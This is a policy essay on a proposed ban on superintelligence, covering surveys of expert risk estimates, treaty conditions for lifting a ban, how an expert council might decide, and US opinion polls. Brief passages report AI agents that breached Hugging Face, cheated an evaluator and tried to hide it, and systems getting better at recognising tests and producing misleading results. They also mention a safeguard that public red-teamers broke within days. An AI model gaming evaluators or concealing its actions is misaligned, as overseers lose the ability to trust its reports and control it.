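The most quoted figures come from the research group AI Impacts' autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results for one version of the survey's question on extinction, which drew 1,321 answers. Three other studies used different questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, let researchers name their greatest worry in their own words. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

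| Survey | When and who | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023, 1,321 AI researchers | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024, 4,260 AI researchers | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025, 272 experts | Chance of a catastrophe by 2030 (such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses), for each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 risks, or for 5 if people take pragmatic precautions |
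| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026, AI experts | Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Only the AI Impacts question is about extinction or something equally permanent. O'Donovan and colleagues' 3% figure doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about fraud that is already happening. They object that the AI Impacts survey hides how uncertain researchers are by asking for a probability. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the survey. He declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

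AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question gave similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%, so the exact wording probably matters little. But this does not show that the respondents know the odds, or that people who declined to take part would have agreed with them. The results can depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question, the mean was 50.5%.

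Individual estimates are even harder to compare, and they can't sensibly be averaged, because their time frames and assumptions differ. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from people who have worked at leading labs. Hubinger gives more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50% with no stated date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

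Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than human researchers' estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with nine tenths of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence about the risk.

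Respondents' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. A government that gave every respondent's view equal weight should use the mean, 16.2%, because the minority who expect disaster count too. A sceptic might say that such varied answers are no basis for a ban, and can fairly point out that some people write "50%" when they have no idea. Whether or not the sceptic is right, the premise that experts disagree is the easiest of the four to accept.

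### What kind of consensus the Statement requires

Under the Statement, the ban stays in place until scientists agree that superintelligence can be controlled. The ban does not require them to agree that superintelligence is dangerous.

Suppose 20% of the relevant scientists expected superintelligence to cause a catastrophe, 30% expected it to be safe, and half did not know. A government that banned only technologies that scientists agreed were dangerous would let companies develop it. The Statement would prohibit development, because scientists would not agree that superintelligence was safe either.

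In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Surveys like this are weaker evidence against the Statement than critics might hope. Most of the researchers were presumably thinking of AI in general, and someone can view AI favourably without believing that people could control a superintelligence. By the same reasoning, supporters can't present the lack of agreement on safety as proof that scientists expect disaster.

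The AI Impacts result suggests that scientists had not reached the required consensus in 2023. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% presumably doesn't think that superintelligence "will be done safely", unless they consider that risk safe. Deciding how to measure such a consensus is a separate and harder problem.

### Premise 4: who has to prove what

Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction would be wholly inconsistent with how governments treat other dangers. Governments require the nuclear industry, for example, to take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

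Ball would put the burden of proof on the people who want the law. In the Wiblin interview, he says that a person can bet privately on a view of the future, but a government needs much more certainty before imposing its view on millions. He worries more that early rules will be hard to undo and could lock society into a bad arrangement. For instance, strict rules might eliminate open-source AI, which could turn out to be the best protection against a few overly powerful companies.

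Both sides object to gambling with other people's futures, but they disagree about whether the gamble is developing superintelligence or banning it. Supporters of a ban have the better argument on extinction, because governments can repeal a mistaken ban, however slowly, but extinction is permanent. The deaths of people waiting for a cure would also be permanent, though, and whether the public has consented to either risk is a separate question.

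Even if developers have to prove safety, they could in principle prove it to a regulator, as drug companies do. The case for requiring a broad consensus needs another step. Suppose ten laboratories each judge honestly whether it is safe to build superintelligence, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead by mistake is

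1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Real laboratories read the same papers and share many errors, so the true figure would be lower. But when anyone may build superintelligence, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone whether it gets built. A single regulator would reduce this problem, although experts are so divided that its decision might depend mainly on which ones it hired.

### A worked example: what is a delay worth?

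The following calculation is illustrative. It counts only lives, and some of its numbers are invented. A delay breaks even when the lives it saves by making a catastrophe less likely equal the lives it costs by postponing superintelligence's benefits:

break-even delay = (fall in the chance of catastrophe × deaths in a catastrophe) ÷ lives superintelligence would save each year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. The calculation here assumes that a delay removes the whole difference of 8 percentage points, that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of 8 billion people, and that superintelligence would save 5 million lives a year. The delay then saves 0.08 × 800 million = 64 million lives on average. Superintelligence would save that many in 64 ÷ 5 = 12.8 years, so a delay of that length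 breaks even. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Expected lives saved by the delay | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 million | 12.8 years |
| Superintelligence would save 30 million lives a year | 64 million | 2.1 years |
| A catastrophe would kill everyone | 640 million | 128 years |
| The delay removes only 1 percentage point of risk | 8 million | 1.6 years |
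| The delay removes no risk | 0 | No delay is worthwhile |

All three inputs matter, and for anyone who also counts future generations, extinction outweighs everything else. But only the amount of risk that delay removes can make every delay pointless, and that input has the least evidence behind it. The experts compared a world of slow progress with one of rapid progress, but they did not estimate what ten years of alignment research under a ban would achieve.

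Under a conditional ban, unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023, the risk should be much lower when development resumes, but the wait could be 5 years or 100. The calculation also leaves out many benefits that a ban would postpone, and the possibility that the ban makes the world less safe.

### Is the Statement too vague to act on?

Ball attacked the Statement as soon as it came out. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, describes the exchange in his post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought any policy concrete enough to carry out the Statement "would not feel nice to sign", because it would require a global body with enormous power. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

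The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that many of them share a goal and work out the plan afterwards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute compared the Statement with the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not begin by defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He is right, but this is more an objection to the policy than to the petition.

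Tegmark and Ball debated the question again in November 2025 on a programme hosted by Liron Shapira. According to the summary *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, Tegmark said that regulators wouldn't need to define superintelligence, because they could require companies to demonstrate that their systems will not cause specified harms. This deals with the vagueness by describing a different policy, safety standards for advanced AI in general.

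Since then, MIRI's treaty and the bill from Sanders and Casar have shown that people can turn the Statement into legal text. But the Statement leaves a lot undecided, since a signer could support either MIRI's limit on training or Aguirre's much higher one. Precise limits are also risky because they can become outdated. Ball predicted in the Wiblin interview that this would happen to compute thresholds, and it already has to the one in the Californian and New York laws.

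### A veto, and a double standard?

DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that the Statement amounts to a permanent ban because nobody can cleanly satisfy its conditions. A few determined dissenters might be able to block superintelligence forever, and some of them may dislike it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as unemployment.

The Statement requires only "broad" consensus, which can exist even when a few scientists disagree, as it does on whether people are warming the climate. But the Statement gives no percentage and no way to discount objections made in bad faith, so a few objectors could still block development. Supporters can reply that the rule is meant to hold back development while scientists have honest doubts about control, and that without it the most confident laboratory would decide.

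One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two criteria. Probably none has. Even medicines need only an agency's approval, not a vote or general agreement among scientists.

The level of safety demanded is less unusual, though. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that moving from everyday reliability to aviation's level takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. A drug company can start gathering evidence by trying a new medicine on a few volunteers, but if premise 2 is right, there may be no equally small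 trial of a superintelligence.

### Can anyone learn to control it without building it?

Ball told his fellow debaters online that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said never to build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" clause because he couldn't see how existing research would proceed under it. Engineers usually learn what goes wrong by building things, and Claude's history supports his objection. Anthropic discovered the gap in its safety training only because it had built models that could use tools.

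Supporters can answer that the Statement would prohibit only superintelligence, leaving researchers free to study weaker systems. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were well behind the frontier by then. How much research a treaty would allow depends on which systems it prohibits.

The key question is whether lessons from weaker systems apply to superintelligence. If they do, researchers can make progress on safe control during a ban. If they don't, the Statement's condition may be impossible to meet, as Ball fears. But the first superintelligence would then also be the first real test of the safety methods, which anyone who accepts premise 2 will see as a reason not to build it.

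### Could AI do the alignment research?

A ban might also be unnecessary if AI could solve alignment faster than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults, including deception and flattery, to fix in other models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tested it. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

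This is strong evidence that AI can speed up some alignment work. However, Anthropic says that the tests are only stand-ins for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the fixes "persist after extensive RL [reinforcement learning] training on other tasks". Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose faults that public benchmarks can measure. They cite an argument that automated research is more dangerous where people have to judge the results themselves, because they may not notice the errors. People would have to make that kind of judgement to decide whether a system more capable than they are is deceiving them.

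Barrett and colleagues add that AI-written safety arguments can look coherent without giving the people in charge any real understanding. A government that approved superintelligence based on such an argument would be trusting the AI that wrote it.

AI could still help with safety research during a ban. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace with AI that is beginning to build itself, which would be easier if that building stopped. MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use, so they could continue this kind of work. But if today's models are too weak to solve alignment, researchers would need stronger ones, which might be too dangerous to build before alignment is solved.

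## How would anyone know that scientific consensus had been reached?

Whether people or AI systems do the alignment research, somebody has to decide when it has succeeded. The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't specify who. If a treaty only copied its wording, the United States could cite scientists who thought the condition was met while China cited others who disagreed, and the text would not settle the dispute. Drafters would have to name a body to decide, write the exact question it must answer, and set a decision rule, such as the share of members who must agree.

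### Finke's four tests for ending a ban

Few people have studied how a treaty on AI should loosen. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July (Finke 2026), assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a treaty that caps training compute, as MIRI's draft does. Meeting a relaxation condition would raise the cap, probably in several steps. Finke looked for models in arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that defines the success that would end the treaty. Their provisions for ending mostly cover states that want to leave early. A treaty that ended when scientists reached a particular finding would therefore be new.

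Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition:

- **Accuracy:** it should be met only once the risks have been dealt with, even though companies will try hard to meet it sooner.
- **Verifiability:** all parties should be able to see whether it has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** governments should keep enough control over their own affairs to be willing to sign.
- **Precedent:** something similar should have worked in an earlier treaty.

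Accuracy and verifiability usually conflict, because progress in safety research is hard to establish beyond dispute. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably put sovereignty first.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
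|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |

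These scores are Finke's own judgements, and some are debatable. Finke rates precedent for "no condition" as low in the text but medium in the table. Under international law, the parties to a treaty without a condition can still end it if they all agree. The high verifiability score for an absence of incidents seems generous because, as Finke notes, it can be unclear whether a system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, so drafters would have to decide how many are acceptable. A few years with few incidents under a cap would also be weak evidence about what would happen without one.

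Preparedness is the only option with a high score for accuracy. It covers safety research and society's readiness for problems such as mass unemployment and stronger cyberattacks. Expert consensus is one way to establish preparedness, but Finke doesn't think anyone can yet specify how much is enough, and recommends putting off the decision. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation drafted conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The conditions would then need the signatories' approval. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

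The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised to research the ozone layer but accepted no binding cuts in emissions. Binding cuts came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose restrictions first, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

The weak point of this plan is deadlock. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the five years to run out. Disagreement would probably end the ban under Finke's plan, whereas it keeps the ban in place under the Statement. Finke suggests the treaty could let a chosen group of signatories decide. That would stop a small state from blocking a decision, but the United States and China would surely both insist on belonging to the group.

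Scher and colleagues choose the opposite default, and their agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Besides a monitored global project, they suggest requiring:

- a field of alignment research with a "years-long track record" of solving problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology.

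Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The track record is a valuable addition because a series of solved problems is harder to produce on demand than a favourable opinion. But Scher and colleagues don't specify how many years or which problems, and the record would come from systems much weaker than the ones the treaty forbids. The United States or China could presumably also use its veto to keep the restrictions after scientists had agreed to lift them.

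### What should the experts be asked?

A treaty could ask an expert council for one overall number. Finke considers asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. (As printed, the paper's rule would end the agreement if it made extinction substantially *less* likely, which must be a slip.) Governments need this number most, but nobody can check it. It also depends on politics and economics, which machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of. Finke adds that governments might be more or less cautious than the council, and would then resent being bound by its answer. It would partly solve that problem if the council only estimated the risk and the treaty stated how much risk is acceptable, since that is a political choice.

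The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems. Finke gives three examples of what the list might include: AI systems with mathematically provable guarantees, systems that withstand determined attempts to extract harmful output, and systems whose outputs people can fully explain from what happens inside them. Drafters could also borrow from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting in May. But someone would have to define what counts as solving each problem, and the list might leave out the one that turns out to matter. Finke warns that none of the three examples would be sufficient alone.

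A third possibility is to have the council review a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system will be safe in a particular use. This is the most concrete task, since reviewers can challenge each assumption and demand another experiment. However, the Statement would lift the whole ban at once, and a good safety case for one design doesn't justify letting a different company build something else. The treaty would have to change so that approval was granted one system at a time, like a licence.

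The safety case seems to be the best basis for a decision, with the list of problems as a minimum that every case must meet. The council could still collect each member's probability estimate, because a vote alone doesn't show how worried the dissenters are.

### Fifteen experts against five

Suppose governments agree to allow a project to build a superintelligent system only if the risk of it causing an irreversible catastrophe is below 1%. A council of 20 reviews the design. Fifteen members estimate the risk at 0.1%, and five estimate it at 30%. These numbers are invented.

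The mean estimate is

(15 × 0.1% + 5 × 30%) ÷ 20 ≈ 7.6%,

far above the limit. The median, the middle estimate when all 20 are in order, is 0.1%, far below it. The geometric mean, which multiplies the 20 estimates together and takes the twentieth root, gives high outliers less weight and comes to about 0.4%.

| Decision rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| More than half put the risk below 1% | 15 votes, 11 needed | Approve |
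| Two thirds put it below 1% | 15 votes, 14 needed | Approve |
| Four fifths put it below 1% | 15 votes, 16 needed | Refuse |
| Everyone puts it below 1% | 15 votes, 20 needed | Refuse |
| Median below 1% | 0.1% | Approve |
| Geometric mean below 1% | 0.4% | Approve |
| Mean below 1% | 7.6% | Refuse |

"Broad scientific consensus" could reasonably mean agreement by two thirds or by four fifths, and the two thresholds give opposite answers here. Under the four-fifths threshold, replacing one of the five pessimists with an optimist would reverse the decision, so governments would fight hard over appointments.

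The mean has a different problem, which is that any member could block a project by exaggerating. If 19 members said 0.1% and one said 20%, the mean would be about 1.1% and the council would refuse. The median is less sensitive to exaggeration, but only because it doesn't reflect how worried the minority is. It would still be 0.1% if the five pessimists were certain of disaster.

None of these rules takes account of why the five disagree. If they have found a flaw that the others missed, their small number hardly matters. If they distrust the whole field, more experiments on this design may never satisfy them. A better procedure might let any few members file a specific written objection, which outside testers would investigate before a vote requiring a four-fifths majority. Dissenters could then force the majority to look at a problem but could not block development forever.

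### How governments settle other scientific disputes

The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Governments approve the main summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown it later. But a government could use the same power to block the one sentence a superintelligence treaty would need. The IPCC also takes six to seven years over each round of reports, which would be far too slow to track AI at its present speed, though less of a problem once a treaty had halted development.

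The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels are a closer match. At least every four years, experts review the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and the available technology and its costs. The technology panel also advises on narrow questions, such as whether a restricted chemical has a workable substitute in a particular use. The parties then decide whether to allow an exemption. Some of the experts come from industry because people there know the substitutes.

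A council that reviewed safety cases could work in much the same way, with experts answering a technical question and governments making the decision. But chemists could test a new refrigerant on a small scale first, which may not be possible with a superintelligence.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

A global body of experts on AI already exists. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, a resolution of 26 August 2025, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must publish a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can issue shorter briefs on particular topics. It may not cover military AI.

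The secretary-general chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa. The United States and China have two members each. The other members' fields range from machine learning to children's use of technology, so only some specialise in controlling advanced AI.

In its preliminary report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) said that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". It also said there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would follow instructions, and that the leading systems were getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The report is the nearest thing to an official answer on whether the Statement's first condition was met, and it implies that it was not.

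The panel's first brief, on 21 September, was about the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It describes how agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It said that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control today's agents, let alone more capable ones.

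The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. According to its page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief gives no probability or date and makes no recommendations. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still criticized the panel's account as one-sided, arguing that it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about AI models. Both descriptions can be true of the same incident, but the difference matters for a treaty because better alignment research would fix only the technical problem.

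Declaring that scientists had reached consensus might fit this panel's mandate, which is to document scientific consensus and disagreement, and the panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. A finding that most experts think a certain method works would describe expert opinion rather than give advice. But if a treaty ended the ban automatically once the panel made that finding, the panel would in effect be deciding policy, which the resolution rules out. It also could not assess a system that a defence ministry was building.

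The UN Scientific Panel on AI has no published decision rule. The resolution left the panel to write its own procedures. The panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" of members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticize the panel for not defining this threshold or explaining how it treats minority views. If five of twenty experts put the risk at 30% and the other fifteen disagreed, the panel might well still report a broad consensus, and readers would not learn of the minority's estimate.

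American opposition is another obstacle. In February 2026, a US representative said of the panel, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to the Inquirer. Even an American government willing to sign a superintelligence treaty would probably want a body it had helped to design. The General Assembly can also reconsider the panel's mandate at the session that begins in September 2027.

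The UN panel is therefore better suited to reporting what scientists think than to approving a design. A treaty would need a smaller body of specialists with the legal power to see confidential evidence.

### Company influence and secret evidence

Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, as Oweke notes. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them, one at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the main committee and allowed at most three people with industry ties in each working group. This seems a good rule for a council that decides whether companies may build superintelligence. The council would still need to question company researchers, who have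 the most experience with frontier models.

Funding can also create conflicts of interest. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish the amounts and conditions of its donations and each member's interests, though they say the funding isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. In September the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after a Byline Times investigation into the panel's links with funders of OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*).

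Companies could object to some members as well. Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines to the General Assembly, and Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence. These public positions are not financial conflicts of interest, but a developer whose design the council refused would cite them.

Even an impartial council can judge only the evidence it sees. For its September brief, the UN panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by the evaluation group METR. Suppose a company tests a control method 50 times, it fails five times, and the company publishes only the 45 successes. Outside scientists could then sincerely agree that the method never fails. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they begin, and a treaty could require the same for safety tests.

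Full publication might be dangerous, though, because others could learn how to build a superintelligent system from the evidence that one is safe. The council might have to examine that evidence in secret, and other scientists would have to trust its conclusion without being able to check it. A small group with security clearance could do this work well, but its conclusion would not be the broad scientific consensus that the Statement requires.

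Companies would also have a strong incentive to satisfy the letter of a condition. Finke describes a safeguard that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The safeguard would have satisfied a treaty condition modelled on the first test. The council could keep its tests secret and change them often. But developers would then not know what standard they had to meet, and governments could no longer check for themselves whether the condition had been met.

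Opponents of superintelligence could also manipulate a condition for lifting the ban. If the treaty required several years without a serious AI incident, they could prolong the ban by causing one.

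## What would count as public consent?

Even if an expert council approved a design, the Statement on Superintelligence would keep the ban in place until the public strongly supported lifting it. The argument for this condition is that people who bear an extreme risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. A surgeon who is sure an operation is safe still needs the patient's permission. If a superintelligence escaped control, its victims would include billions of people who had no stake in the company that built it and no vote in the country that allowed it. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Hardin's launch release, wants the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future".

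Scientists can judge what a system would probably do, but they have no special authority on whether people should want it. If a company proved that its superintelligence would always obey its owner, the council might well call it safe. The system could still cause problems that more alignment research would not solve. It could put most people out of work, and its obedience might make the owner more powerful than any government. Some people would also lose their sense of purpose if a machine did everything they were proud of better than they could.

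### Have elected governments already consented?

The usual reply is that nobody voted on the printing press or the mobile phone. On this view, people elect the governments that decide what companies may build, and can vote those governments out if they dislike the result.

This is a good reply for technologies that society can adopt gradually and correct after accidents. Votes on more dangerous technologies are rare, but Austria held one in 1978. Austrians voted, by 50.5% to 49.5%, against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened.

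Elected governments have probably not consented to superintelligence either. Companies are pursuing it because no law stops them, which is different from a legislature debating the risk and accepting it. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered American voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Distrust does not cancel a government's authority, since people still owe taxes to governments they distrust, but it does make voters' silence poor evidence that they agree. Even a popular American government could not consent on behalf of people in other countries.

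A harder objection is that a ban also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a patient whom a superintelligence might have cured. Supporters of the ban have to argue that exposing someone to a new danger requires their permission, but leaving them without a new benefit does not. Critics can answer that a ban does more than withhold a benefit, because it stops willing developers from helping willing patients. That answer would be strong for most medicines, but it is weaker here because the patients could not accept a risk of extinction for themselves without imposing it on everyone else.

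### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The institute released a poll with the Statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

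According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of respondents said such AI should never be developed, and 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. These two groups make up the 64% reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute sponsored the poll and also gives money to Transformer's publisher.

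The institute also reported that only 5% supported the status quo, and Max Tegmark said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Both statements overstate the opposition, because the 5% includes only people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". It leaves out those who chose development through normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well. Bryson Gillette combined the two groups and found that 16% accepted development under current conditions. A further 16% were ambiguous. Opponents still outnumbered supporters four to one.

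The 64% combines the 34% who wanted to wait until scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe with the 30% who opposed it. If scientists confirmed this, the first group would presumably accept the technology. Adding the 16% who already did gives 50%, with the 30% still opposed and the rest ambiguous or unsure. So scientists could reach their consensus while only half the public wanted the technology, and few people would call that strong support. These are guesses about how people would react to an event that may be decades away, but they suggest that the second condition could matter even after the first was met.

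Some of the opposition is about power more than safety in the narrow sense. In the same survey, 65% thought the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, almost the same share as for human extinction (66%). But respondents ranked international scientific organisations highest when asked who should decide whether and how to build it. Many people might therefore be content to let experts decide, which would make the two conditions overlap more.

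Anthony Aguirre said of the institute's poll of 2,000 Americans, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK", and added that the institute had done so. The poll did not measure opinion in other countries.

### How the question changes the answer

Later American polls that asked a simple for-or-against question also found majorities against superintelligence. In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including persuasion. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). Earlier that month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the bill from Sanders and Casar, and 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back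 Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). But the question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the result doesn't show which part they supported. The Statement also doesn't propose a permanent ban.

Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems falls when pollsters offer a milder alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on advanced AI, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies. A ban on more powerful systems lost by three to one against mandatory safety standards, while a temporary ban won by almost four to one against no rules at all. The word "temporary" may have helped, but the alternative probably mattered more.

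Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, offered US adults four options for what AI companies should do. Slowing down was more popular than stopping, although 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded that month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

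| Poll of Americans | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, Sept–Oct 2025, 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Same poll | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
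| Data for Progress, Sept 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | For or against a pause plus a permanent superintelligence ban | 68% for, 25% against |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026, adults | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette, late Sept 2026, 1,000 registered voters | For or against companies building superintelligent AI | 58% against |

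People also tend to agree with any cautious proposal they rate on its own. In the 2025 survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. These figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. Some of them may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, but others probably just liked the sound of each proposal.

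Leading questions make this worse. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a September 2025 poll of 2,000 adults published by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could soon be used dangerously, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or blackmail users. Surprisingly, only 63% said yes. Fox News asked a better question in December 2025 by giving voters a reason to hurry. About eight in ten still preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, though the word "careful" makes that option easy to choose.

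The most consistent finding is about the pace of AI development, and it comes from pollsters who aren't campaigning on the issue. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

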